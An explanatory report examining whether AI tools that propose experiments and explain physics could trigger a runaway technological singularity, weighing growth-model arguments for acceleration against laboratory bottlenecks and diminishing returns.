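# Could AI tools that propose experiments and explain physics bring about a singularity?

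## The proposed loop and what would count as a singularity

AI tools can now read scientific papers, suggest experiments and explain physical theory, and some physicists have begun using them. Many people expect this to speed up science. A more radical idea is that better science could lead to better tools, which would speed up science further, so that technological progress would keep accelerating. Writers on the future of technology call this a singularity.

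For example, a physicist might be studying how a new material carries electric current. She has a few curves and three possible explanations for their shape. She gives a language model the curves and the relevant papers, and asks what to measure next. The model suggests varying the frequency of the current, because the response should keep the same shape at every temperature under one explanation but not under the other two. She checks that the measurement will not damage the sample, runs it, and asks the model to explain the result. The shape changes with temperature, which rules out one explanation, so she asks what to measure next to decide between the remaining two.

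The physicist is invented, but her problem is close to a real one. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) presents QUANTA, a system that chooses and runs electrical measurements on quantum materials. In one set, frequency sweeps from about 18 to 3,555 hertz produced curves whose shape changed with temperature. That ruled out a fixed response that only grows or shrinks, but it did not settle whether several processes were at work or a single process with changing dynamics. People still mount QUANTA's samples, rewire its apparatus, authorise physical interventions and answer for the scientific claims. The research loop is this cycle in which AI proposes and explains, people test, and the results inform the next proposals.

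### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews how scientists use these models, from searching the literature to planning chemical syntheses.

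To predict a physics paper well, a model has to learn a good deal of physics, including which techniques suit which questions, what values are normal, and how an argument from data to mechanism usually runs. But it learns this from what authors chose to write down, and they rarely describe the quirks of their own laboratory's apparatus. *HERA* (2026), an assessment of an agent that measures quantum devices, shows how models can fail without such details. The experimenters gave models a collection of measurement protocols, software and references, built partly from laboratory notebooks, and then repeated the test with a cut-down version. With the smaller collection, one model disagreed with the human expert. Another agreed with the expert but relied on claims that its measurements did not support. The second failure is arguably worse, because someone who checked only the answer would miss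 it.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) defines an agent as a language model with tools, access to files and a persistent working loop. While a chatbot produces text and waits for the next question, an agent can also write commands, such as to run a calculation or change the voltage on an instrument. Software executes each command and returns the result to the model, which then issues another command, until the agent reaches its goal or someone stops it.

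### One trip round the loop

The loop begins with reading, and the model does most of it. It can read far more papers than a physicist has time for and can sometimes turn one into a working procedure. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026), an agent used the scientific literature to run an experiment that measured how much a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, leaks out of the two states used for computation.

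Next, the model proposes measurements. QUANTA follows the principle that the best measurement is the one that most reduces scientific uncertainty. This is demanding because the system needs a list of the explanations that haven't been ruled out and some idea of what each predicts. The physicist then chooses among the proposals. They would use her samples and instrument time, and even a safe, feasible proposal may not be worth a week of work.

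Validation means testing whether a hypothesis is true. In experimental physics, this takes an apparatus, which usually needs people to build and run it. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) points out that in many applications, the model decides what to do or writes the control code, while a special-purpose program handles the feedback from the instrument. The optics agents are more directly involved, since they receive a camera image and choose the next adjustment or measurement themselves. Even so, somebody has to build the bench and notice when the instructions make no sense. The qubit experimenters deliberately gave their agent such an instruction, asking it to find eight resonators in a frequency range that contained only four, and a person stepped in partway through.

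*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* divides interpretation between the model and the physicist, with the larger part going to the physicist, who must deduce the physical principle from the output, test the range over which it holds, connect it to independent evidence and endorse it publicly. Some of this reflects institutional rules that could change, such as most journals accepting only human authors. Independent evidence would still be necessary if models could be authors.

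The result then feeds back to both the scientists and the tools. The scientists now know which explanation has failed and can ask a better question the same afternoon. A language model, however, does not ordinarily learn permanently from an experiment it proposed. For the tools to improve, developers have to retrain the model on the new findings, or the findings have to advance AI in some other way, such as through a better computer chip. Until then, the model has access to the result only when someone includes it in the input text.

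The steps can take very different amounts of time. In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student at the University of Vienna, had spent months with his colleagues looking for a way to observe a particular quantum state. He gave the problem to Melvin, a program he had written to design quantum experiments (it was not a language model), and by the next morning it had produced a design. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, the experiment took four more years to produce results. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go once round a feedback loop its generation time. The generation time in Melvin's case was more than four years, of which the program ran for one night.

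### Fast science and runaway science

"AI will accelerate science" can mean several things, and only one of them is a singularity. Suppose that the level of some technology has been doubling every ten years when physicists start using the research loop. Models might find good ideas that had gone unnoticed in the literature, so that the next two doublings take five years each, but the old pace returns once those ideas run out. The pace might instead change permanently, with a doubling every five years from then on. Or each doubling might take less time than the one before. Here, "singularity" means this last outcome, in which technological progress keeps accelerating because each advance speeds up the next. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

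| Outcome | Years per doubling | Years to ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 100 |
| One-off jump in speed | 5, 5, 10, 10 … | 90 |
| Higher but steady speed | 5, 5, 5, 5 … | 50 |
| Rising speed, milder form | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | 29 |
| Rising speed, steeper form | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 20 |

In the steeper form, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years and the curve goes vertical. This is also a singularity in the mathematical sense. In the milder form, growth still overtakes any steady rate, but it never becomes infinite by a particular date. A hundred doublings would take about fifty-two years, and more would always follow. Ord argues that recent models of AI progress have neglected this milder form. Both forms count as a singularity in this report, and neither requires believing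 that growth will actually become infinite. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that, and he expects something to halt the real process before the curve goes vertical. The claim worth debating is that acceleration could last long enough to advance technology very far.

A single rise to a higher, steady growth rate could transform the world, but it would not be a singularity on the definition used here. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of the economics of advanced AI, gives the Industrial Revolution as its example of a permanent rise in the growth rate, from near zero to something over two percent a year.

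The outcomes are also hard to tell apart as they happen. In the table, the steady case stays ahead of both rising cases for more than seventeen years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model of AI development to show, similarly, that rapid progress can occur without any self-amplification and that a process can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible. A run of impressive AI-assisted discoveries or a quiet decade would therefore be only weak evidence for or against a singularity.

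The acceleration must also be self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour. Without this condition, a government could produce something that looked like a runaway by repeatedly doubling its research budget. The condition is severe for the research loop, because the same number of physicists in the same number of laboratories would have to make progress at an ever-increasing rate. They could do this only if the feedback outweighed the growing difficulty of finding anything new.

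### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues note that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other part of the process holds it up. Good's argument also treats design as purely intellectual work, but physics depends on experiments too, and these can take years to give a result.

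Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought such intelligence would drive progress much faster and create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

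Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could involve people as well as machines. Besides computers that "wake up", he listed large networks together with their users, improvements to human biology, and links between people and computers so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. He called this last route intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, because humans already have the hardest parts in place. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. The closest precedent for the research loop is one of the projects he listed, software that combines human intuition with computing power on problems people usually leave to the machine alone.

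Vinge based his expectation of speed on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection works by trial in the real world, while humans can think through "what if" questions and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected faster minds to bring a similar speedup. This reasoning applies to physics only as far as thinking or simulation can replace measurement, and they can't replace it where existing theory doesn't settle what nature will do.

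Vinge also saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The definition used here is looser. It concerns the pace of technology, so it would allow a singularity in which nobody, alone or in a team, became superhuman. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The definition here is closest to the loose sense, but it also requires each advance to speed up the next.

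In *Towards a Science Exocortex*, Yager (2024), of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, proposed a language-model version of Vinge's amplified human. The exocortex would be a swarm of agents around one researcher. Some would operate instruments or explore data, and others would search the literature and suggest ideas. The agents would exchange messages and bring only the most important decisions and outputs to the human. Yager described the ideas as highly speculative. He counted it as an advantage that a user could plug in more advanced agents as other people developed them. But this means that the tools improve through other people's work. The researcher's discoveries need not make the agents any better, and if they do not, any acceleration has to come from better-informed scientists alone.

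The research loop also differs from the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Much of the experimental work in AI R&D is computation, so a capable enough AI might eventually do nearly all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. That loop largely does without people and physical laboratories, whereas the research loop still depends on both and is subject to the delays they cause. An intelligence explosion inside AI companies is one possible route to a singularity, and it could happen without any new physics experiments.

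Opinion is divided on whether the research loop would keep accelerating, greatly speed up science before reaching a limit, or make little or no difference. The answer depends on four disputed questions: how good AI-proposed experiments are, whether AI's explanations advance human understanding, whether laboratory testing can keep pace, and whether faster science leads to better AI.

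## The case that the loop could run away

On 19 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports that Hassabis said he had debated whether to use the line and wanted to be open about what he thought. His reasons for the claim were that software agents were becoming useful, AI coding was starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

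In a conversation at Stanford the same week, which McDowell (2026) published, he explained that by "singularity" he meant the period around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as general as a person's. He expects AGI in about 2030. He expects its effect to be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and to happen ten times as fast, over a decade rather than a century, and he thinks even this is probably an underestimate. A change of that size could still come in one burst and then settle down, so it would not necessarily be a singularity as defined here.

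His best example of AI transforming a science is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures in about fifty years of laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from those and predicted about 200 million more, taking seconds for each. But the predictions did not improve AlphaFold itself, and progress can run away only if the results of research increase the capacity for research.

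### The condition for runaway growth

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation of this kind:

g = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. R is effective research effort, the useful work of people and machines together, counted in human researchers. The constant c only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is called the "fishing-out effect". If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

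Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A high r means that more research in the field still improves the technology substantially.

To add feedback to this model, suppose that R rises in proportion to A^k, so that a 1 percent improvement in technology raises effective research effort by k percent. Almost every useful technology has some feedback of this sort. The philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, and it presumably helped Xerox's own engineers design the next copier. But k was so small that the feedback died out almost at once.

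Replacing R with A^k makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λk − β). If λk is greater than β, or equivalently if **k·r is greater than 1**, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. This requires the feedback to add research effort faster than the remaining problems use it up.

The table assumes that λ and β are 1 and that technology initially grows at 2 percent a year. Only the feedback strength differs between rows.

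| Feedback strength (k) | Years to 2× | Years to 4× | Years to 8× | Years to 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 50 | 150 | 350 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 117 | 235 | 426 |
| 1 | 35 | 69 | 104 | 139 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 50 | 65 | 75 |

At k = 1.5, a growth rate that starts at 2 percent reaches 4 percent after 50 years, 8 percent after 75 and 20 percent after 90. Mathematically, it becomes infinite after 1/(0.5·g0) years, where g0 is the starting growth rate. That is 100 years for a 2 percent start and 20 years for a 10 percent start.

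At k = 0.3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to about 62 percent of its former value. The feedback still shortens the time needed for a sixteenfold gain from 750 years to 426. It helps more if the human workforce is also growing. If the number of human researchers increases by 2 percent a year, technology would eventually grow at a steady rate of about 2.9 percent a year, compared with 2 percent without the feedback.

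This simplified model represents all of technology as one number, holds λ, β and k constant however far technology advances, and assumes that every discovery improves research immediately. The last assumption matters a good deal for physics. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least six months because somebody has to make a sample and measure it, the loop cannot produce the vertical curve. It can produce at most the milder form of singularity, and only if the gains from each round grow fast enough.

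### Why the feedback might be strong enough

People have driven a similar loop before. For most of the last 10,000 years, better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth of world output accelerated greatly over that period, although output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years. In a 1993 study that Ord describes, the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, a pattern that would reach infinity in a finite time if it continued.

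The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then, wealth has bought better laboratories but has not automatically produced more scientists. AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, because money buys computer chips and chips can run AI workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the software version of this loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, they enlarge the effective workforce, which then builds better systems.

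If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so k would be 1. The outcome would then depend on whether r was greater than 1. Ord regards 1 as a lower bound for k, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

The calculation depends on counting AI researchers by the head, which is questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT papers. The paper calls this implausible, and the equivalent claim about physics is surely implausible too. A million copies of a model that cannot recognise a worthwhile experiment would do less useful research than a million physicists, and might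 do less than one physicist. Effective research effort has to mean useful work, so k may be well below 1 even when the number of copies doubles on schedule.

A physics result also has to go through more steps before it improves the tools. The most obvious route is through computer chips, which depend on materials and devices that physicists study. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself. It puts better AI software at about 50 percent, better chip technology at about 65 percent and the production of more chips at about 80 percent. These are judgements that the piece supports only with qualitative argument. They also assume that AI has already automated the research, whereas people still run the experiments in the research loop. Even so, they give physicists a larger part in the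 runaway case than one might expect from a debate mostly about software.

The loop does not have to close inside one laboratory either. A group in one country might find a better material, a chip maker elsewhere might use it, and a third organisation might train a better model on the new chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds, in a model of AI R&D, that sharing improvements between organisations can make the whole system self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Physicists publish most of their results, so this supports the case that the research loop could run away. In the same model, rising difficulty can also end a period of self-amplification.

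### A singularity within six years?

The most developed economic argument replaces the single level of technology with several that affect one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors as a network with a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run larger experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

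There is also an economic loop. When technology raises output, society has more to spend on research and on the chips that run AI workers, and the additional research raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson and colleagues write that for this to happen, each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

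In their model, three quantities determine whether the loop runs away: the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chips, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Using published estimates of diminishing returns, they find that the loop would run away if AI took over only 13 percent of tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, long-run growth would double.

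The distance from 8 to 13 is surprisingly short, but the simple model behaves the same way. With λ and β at 1 and a growing workforce, a k of 0.5 doubles the long-run growth rate, and a k of 1 removes the limit. Each round of feedback adds a fraction of what the previous round added, and the total grows quickly as that fraction gets close to one.

In one simulation that starts from current trends in AI progress, a singularity in the mathematical sense follows within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

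The most important assumption is about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula, Cobb–Douglas, in which plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that AI multiplies the number of theoretical calculations by a million while the number of working cryostats (the refrigerators that cool samples for measurement) stays the same. Under this formula, each doubling of the calculations raises output by the same percentage, however many there already are. In a real laboratory, the extra calculations would soon pile up waiting for a cryostat, which is the problem that weak-link models address. Davidson and colleagues regard bottlenecks as important, and they show that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But the result then depends on the speed of automation, which the simulation does not predict.

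Full automation of software research is also an assumption, not a finding. Anyone who doubts that AI can do all of it, including choosing what to work on, has no reason to accept the six years. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee speed either. Davidson and colleagues say that if the feedback only just exceeds it, many decades could pass before output went to infinity. They call their conclusion "a statement about possibility", which seems the right way to read it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition and say that estimating it with economic feedback included remains to be done.

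(One of the four authors, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. He did this research at the University of Virginia.)

In the model, the six-year result comes mostly from software research, which doesn't require laboratory equipment. But Davidson and colleagues also find that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. They attribute this to returns to research, which have historically diminished much more slowly in chips than elsewhere. If AI-proposed experiments help cause a singularity, they are more likely to do so by improving chips than by advancing physics in general.

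### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress could accelerate enormously even without a runaway. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year. Most of that growth came from a tenfold annual fall in the cost of running a model, and the rest came from a growing supply of chips.

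As long as AI contributes little to research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI research effort matches the human contribution, which they think likely within two decades, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. They then ask how much effort it would take to make a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the past century, in ten years.

The calculation uses the growth equation given above, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so a research workforce growing by 4 percent a year produces technological growth of 1.25 percent a year. Raising that rate tenfold at once takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, rather than ten times, because some of the new researchers duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the higher rate for a decade requires effort to grow by 40 percent a year, which multiplies it by another 29. The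 total rise is about 620-fold. If effort instead grows smoothly with no initial jump, it has to double roughly every year, which is a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes no further growth in the size of training runs and no feedback from AI improving its own software, yet AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The equation converts that increase into more than three hundred years of progress.

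They acknowledge that research also depends on experiments, which need physical labour and equipment, and that some, such as drug trials, take a fixed amount of time. But they argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could produce a century's worth of overall progress even if particle physics made none. They add that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could extract far more from each experiment. If a measurement were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing it and analysing the data. AI could also reanalyse old data, people could move from desk work to running experiments, and robots could eventually take over from them.

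The point about averages is sound for technology as a whole but much weaker for physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less explosive progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy physics. The point about better experiments is more useful to a physicist, and it probably holds where the hard part is choosing what to measure. But better planning can't make a detector collect rare events sooner, although it might lead to a better one.

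In a footnote, they suppose instead that AI researchers first do whatever work can proceed in parallel, so that each new batch of researchers adds less than the one before. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6 percent a year, only a little above the 15 percent that a tenfold speed-up requires in that version. The calculation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included. The margin behind the main result can therefore be enormous or very small, depending on how extra thinking helps, and it is not obvious which account fits an experimental science better.

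Even if they are right, a century of progress in a decade need not be a singularity. Their values of λ and β give an r of about 0.31, so progress would feed on itself only if k were greater than 3.2, meaning that a 1 percent improvement in technology in general raised research effort by more than 3.2 percent. The conservative scenario doesn't require this feedback, because its extra effort comes from continuing to add chips and improve algorithms. If that effort stopped growing at the end of the decade, each further doubling of technology would cut the growth rate to less than a fifth of its previous level.

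### Are the growth assumptions justified?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that believers in a singularity have assumed far more growth than they have argued for. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the strong hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the sustained acceleration. He considers it so unusual that its advocates need strong evidence for it, beyond showing that it is physically possible.

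Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, the historical precedent for a runaway. A well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating growth of the time and had the population becoming infinite by 2026. But the acceleration stopped, and in 2026 there are roughly eight billion people. The projections he cites level off at about eleven billion.

He also has evidence that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Doubling the capacity of computer chips every two years took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

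These figures are a good argument against simply extending a curve, but they do less damage to the models described above, which all already assume that ideas get harder to find. Those models depend on how much progress the additional effort produced. For chips it produced a great deal. Capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes more than twenty doublings, while effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four. Thorstad therefore gives as a warning the same case that Davidson and colleagues treat as the most promising. Drugs look much worse on the same test, and there is no reason to suppose that all of physics resembles chips.

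Thorstad's argument about intelligence itself is stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model requires improvement to become easier as the machine becomes more powerful. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he responds that fifty years of hardware gains have brought diminishing returns in intelligence. Chips that are a million times faster have not made computers a million times more intelligent, though it is unclear what that would mean. In the terms used here, r can be high for chips while k stays low, because extra computing power may not produce useful research at the same rate.

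*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply that Tom Davidson co-wrote, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one and argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. That may well be right about safety, because an AI system could become dangerous after a short burst of progress. But the weak version isn't enough for a singularity, which requires the acceleration to continue. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims about AI and growth as contentious but worth serious consideration, so the two sides are closer on the weak version than their papers' titles suggest.

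The reply also defends the strong version, with evidence that rapid growth is plausible in machine learning and a mathematical model of when to expect it. This partly supplies the argument that Thorstad asked for. But it is about machine learning, where better software and chips can speed up testing as well as thinking. To apply it to the research loop, its defenders would also have to show that k·r can exceed 1 when people have to test the ideas on physical apparatus.

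## The case for a large but limited speed-up

Many people who expect AI to transform science don't expect runaway progress. They think research would speed up until its slowest essential steps, called weak links, set the pace, and in experimental physics most of those steps involve apparatus.

### Thinking is only part of the work

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the argument in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He supposed that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and argued that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, he argued, because the papers don't contain enough data. Only experiments can supply the rest, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the mistaken idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He saw it in the predictions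 of believers in an instant singularity, who had described such an AI solving protein folding within hours, emailing orders to laboratories and building nanotechnology from the proteins that arrived two days later.

He made the same point about particle physics, where he thought physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but people still have to check them against real processes, which happen at their own pace.

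"Nothing new" is too strong, because AlphaFold got a great deal out of existing data. But biologists had to collect those data first, which is Kelly's point. He accepted that a very intelligent AI would speed up discovery, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he rejected the idea that discovery would be "instant".

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts similar limits but expects much more. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a very capable AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Economists ask how much a factory gains from one more worker or machine. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

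He expects several things to limit those returns. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials and laws take time. Some fields also lack data. Particle physics, for example, has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Even so, he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of biology's progress so far has come from a few broadly useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, often made by small groups of talented people. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often with far more talent available. He also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits over time.

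This argument requires a stock of discoveries that existing laboratories could make if somebody thought of them. Biology may well have such a stock, but a physicist whose next question needs a new accelerator has less to gain from AI tools.

### How much faster a project can run

Suppose a project takes twelve months, and reading, planning, calculating and writing take up 40 percent of that time. If AI reduces the time for those steps to zero, 7.2 months of laboratory work remain, and the project runs 12/7.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. In general, if those steps take up a share s of a project's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If AI only makes those steps m times faster, the project runs 1/(1 − s + s/m) times as fast.

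| Share of time in steps that AI can do (s) | Steps 10 times faster | Steps 100 times faster | Steps free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For the project in the example, an AI that does the desk work ten times faster delivers most of the possible gain, and an infinitely fast one would add about 7 percent. The quality of the AI matters much more in the bottom row, where almost all the work is desk work.

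The speed-up can be small. Melvin found a design overnight, but it took four more years to produce results from it. If people would have needed another year to find the design themselves, the program cut a five-year project to four years, a 1.25-fold speed-up. Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up. Speeding up desk work alone would achieve this only if it saved nine-tenths of the time in a typical project. Otherwise, biologists would have to run fewer or shorter experiments for each discovery.

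This is a jump in speed, not a continuing acceleration. As AI improves, the example project reaches 1.56 times its original speed, then 1.66, and levels off at 1.67. Better models then make no difference, because the steps they improve no longer take any time. In the runaway condition, the feedback strength k falls towards zero, so k·r eventually drops below 1 whatever the returns to research are. Doubling the project's speed again would require halving the 7.2 months of laboratory work.

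If ideas also get harder to find, even the higher speed does not last. In the previous section's growth equation, with λ and β equal to 1 and a growing workforce, a one-off 67 percent rise in research effort eventually makes technology 1.67 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to what it was before.

The formula assumes that a project's steps happen one after another and that AI does not change the laboratory steps. If a physicist reads while a sample cools, however, faster reading saves no time, so the speed-up is smaller than the formula gives. The speed-up could be larger if a well-chosen experiment makes three others unnecessary, which shortens the laboratory work.

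### What a laboratory does with the savings

The formula also leaves out money. If AI does the desk work for almost nothing, a laboratory can spend what it saves on technicians and equipment. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this choice. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, treats research as a set of tasks that share a fixed budget. In slightly simplified notation, his equation is:

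rate of progress = c · Z^φ · [average of y^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as chip performance or the survival of heart patients. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and y is the output of each research task. People can do every task, but a laboratory uses a machine for those that a machine can do at a lower cost. AI can therefore help by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the tasks it already does.

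How much either one helps depends on θ (theta), which measures the strength of bottlenecks. For example, suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and one then improves without limit. At θ = 1, the equation gives the ordinary average of the two outputs, which also grows without limit. At θ = 0, it gives the geometric mean, which grows without limit too. At θ = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which never exceeds 2 because the unimproved task limits it.

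Much of the disagreement about a singularity comes from different assumptions about θ. The network model of Davidson and colleagues, which can produce a singularity within six years, uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which θ = 0. Jones thinks θ is closer to −1. He cites a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it to be below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, that study looked at how different people's contributions combine, and the contributions of people and machines might combine differently.

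His other evidence is more informal. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computers have transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research.

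About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With θ at −1, making all the machines infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. The simple formula gives 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 arises because the laboratory could then spend the machines' third of the budget on people. If AI improves only half of the non-labour inputs, and the accelerators, buildings and electricity stay as they are, the factor falls to 1.44.

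Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. Suppose AI and the other machines become infinitely good at whatever they do. If they take over 25 percent of the tasks people now do, progress is at most 4 times as fast. At 90 percent, the limit is 225 times. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, which on these assumptions requires automating slightly more than half of current human research tasks. If people have to do more than half of those tasks outside a computer, Amodei's country of geniuses cannot deliver a tenfold speed-up, however clever the AI is.

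Jones expects the speed-up to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, he thinks a superintelligent AI could multiply the rate of progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work, it might speed up progress only modestly. Under his formula, if a field spends half its budget on apparatus that AI cannot improve, and AI does everything else perfectly and for free, progress becomes only four times as fast. It doubles because the other tasks no longer hold it back, and doubles again because the field can afford twice as much apparatus. Even this may overstate the gain in particle physics, because a second collider does not shorten the years that the first one needs to collect its data.

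The model also gives a rough value for the feedback strength, k. When machines improve by 1 percent, progress speeds up by about a third of a percent, because machines account for about a third of research spending. So even if every advance in technology improved research machines equally, k would start at about 0.33, and r would have to be above 3 for a runaway. Computer chips might meet that threshold at first, since their capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort between 1971 and 2014. But k falls as the machines improve unless AI takes over new tasks, and once k was below 0.2, chips would no longer meet the threshold.

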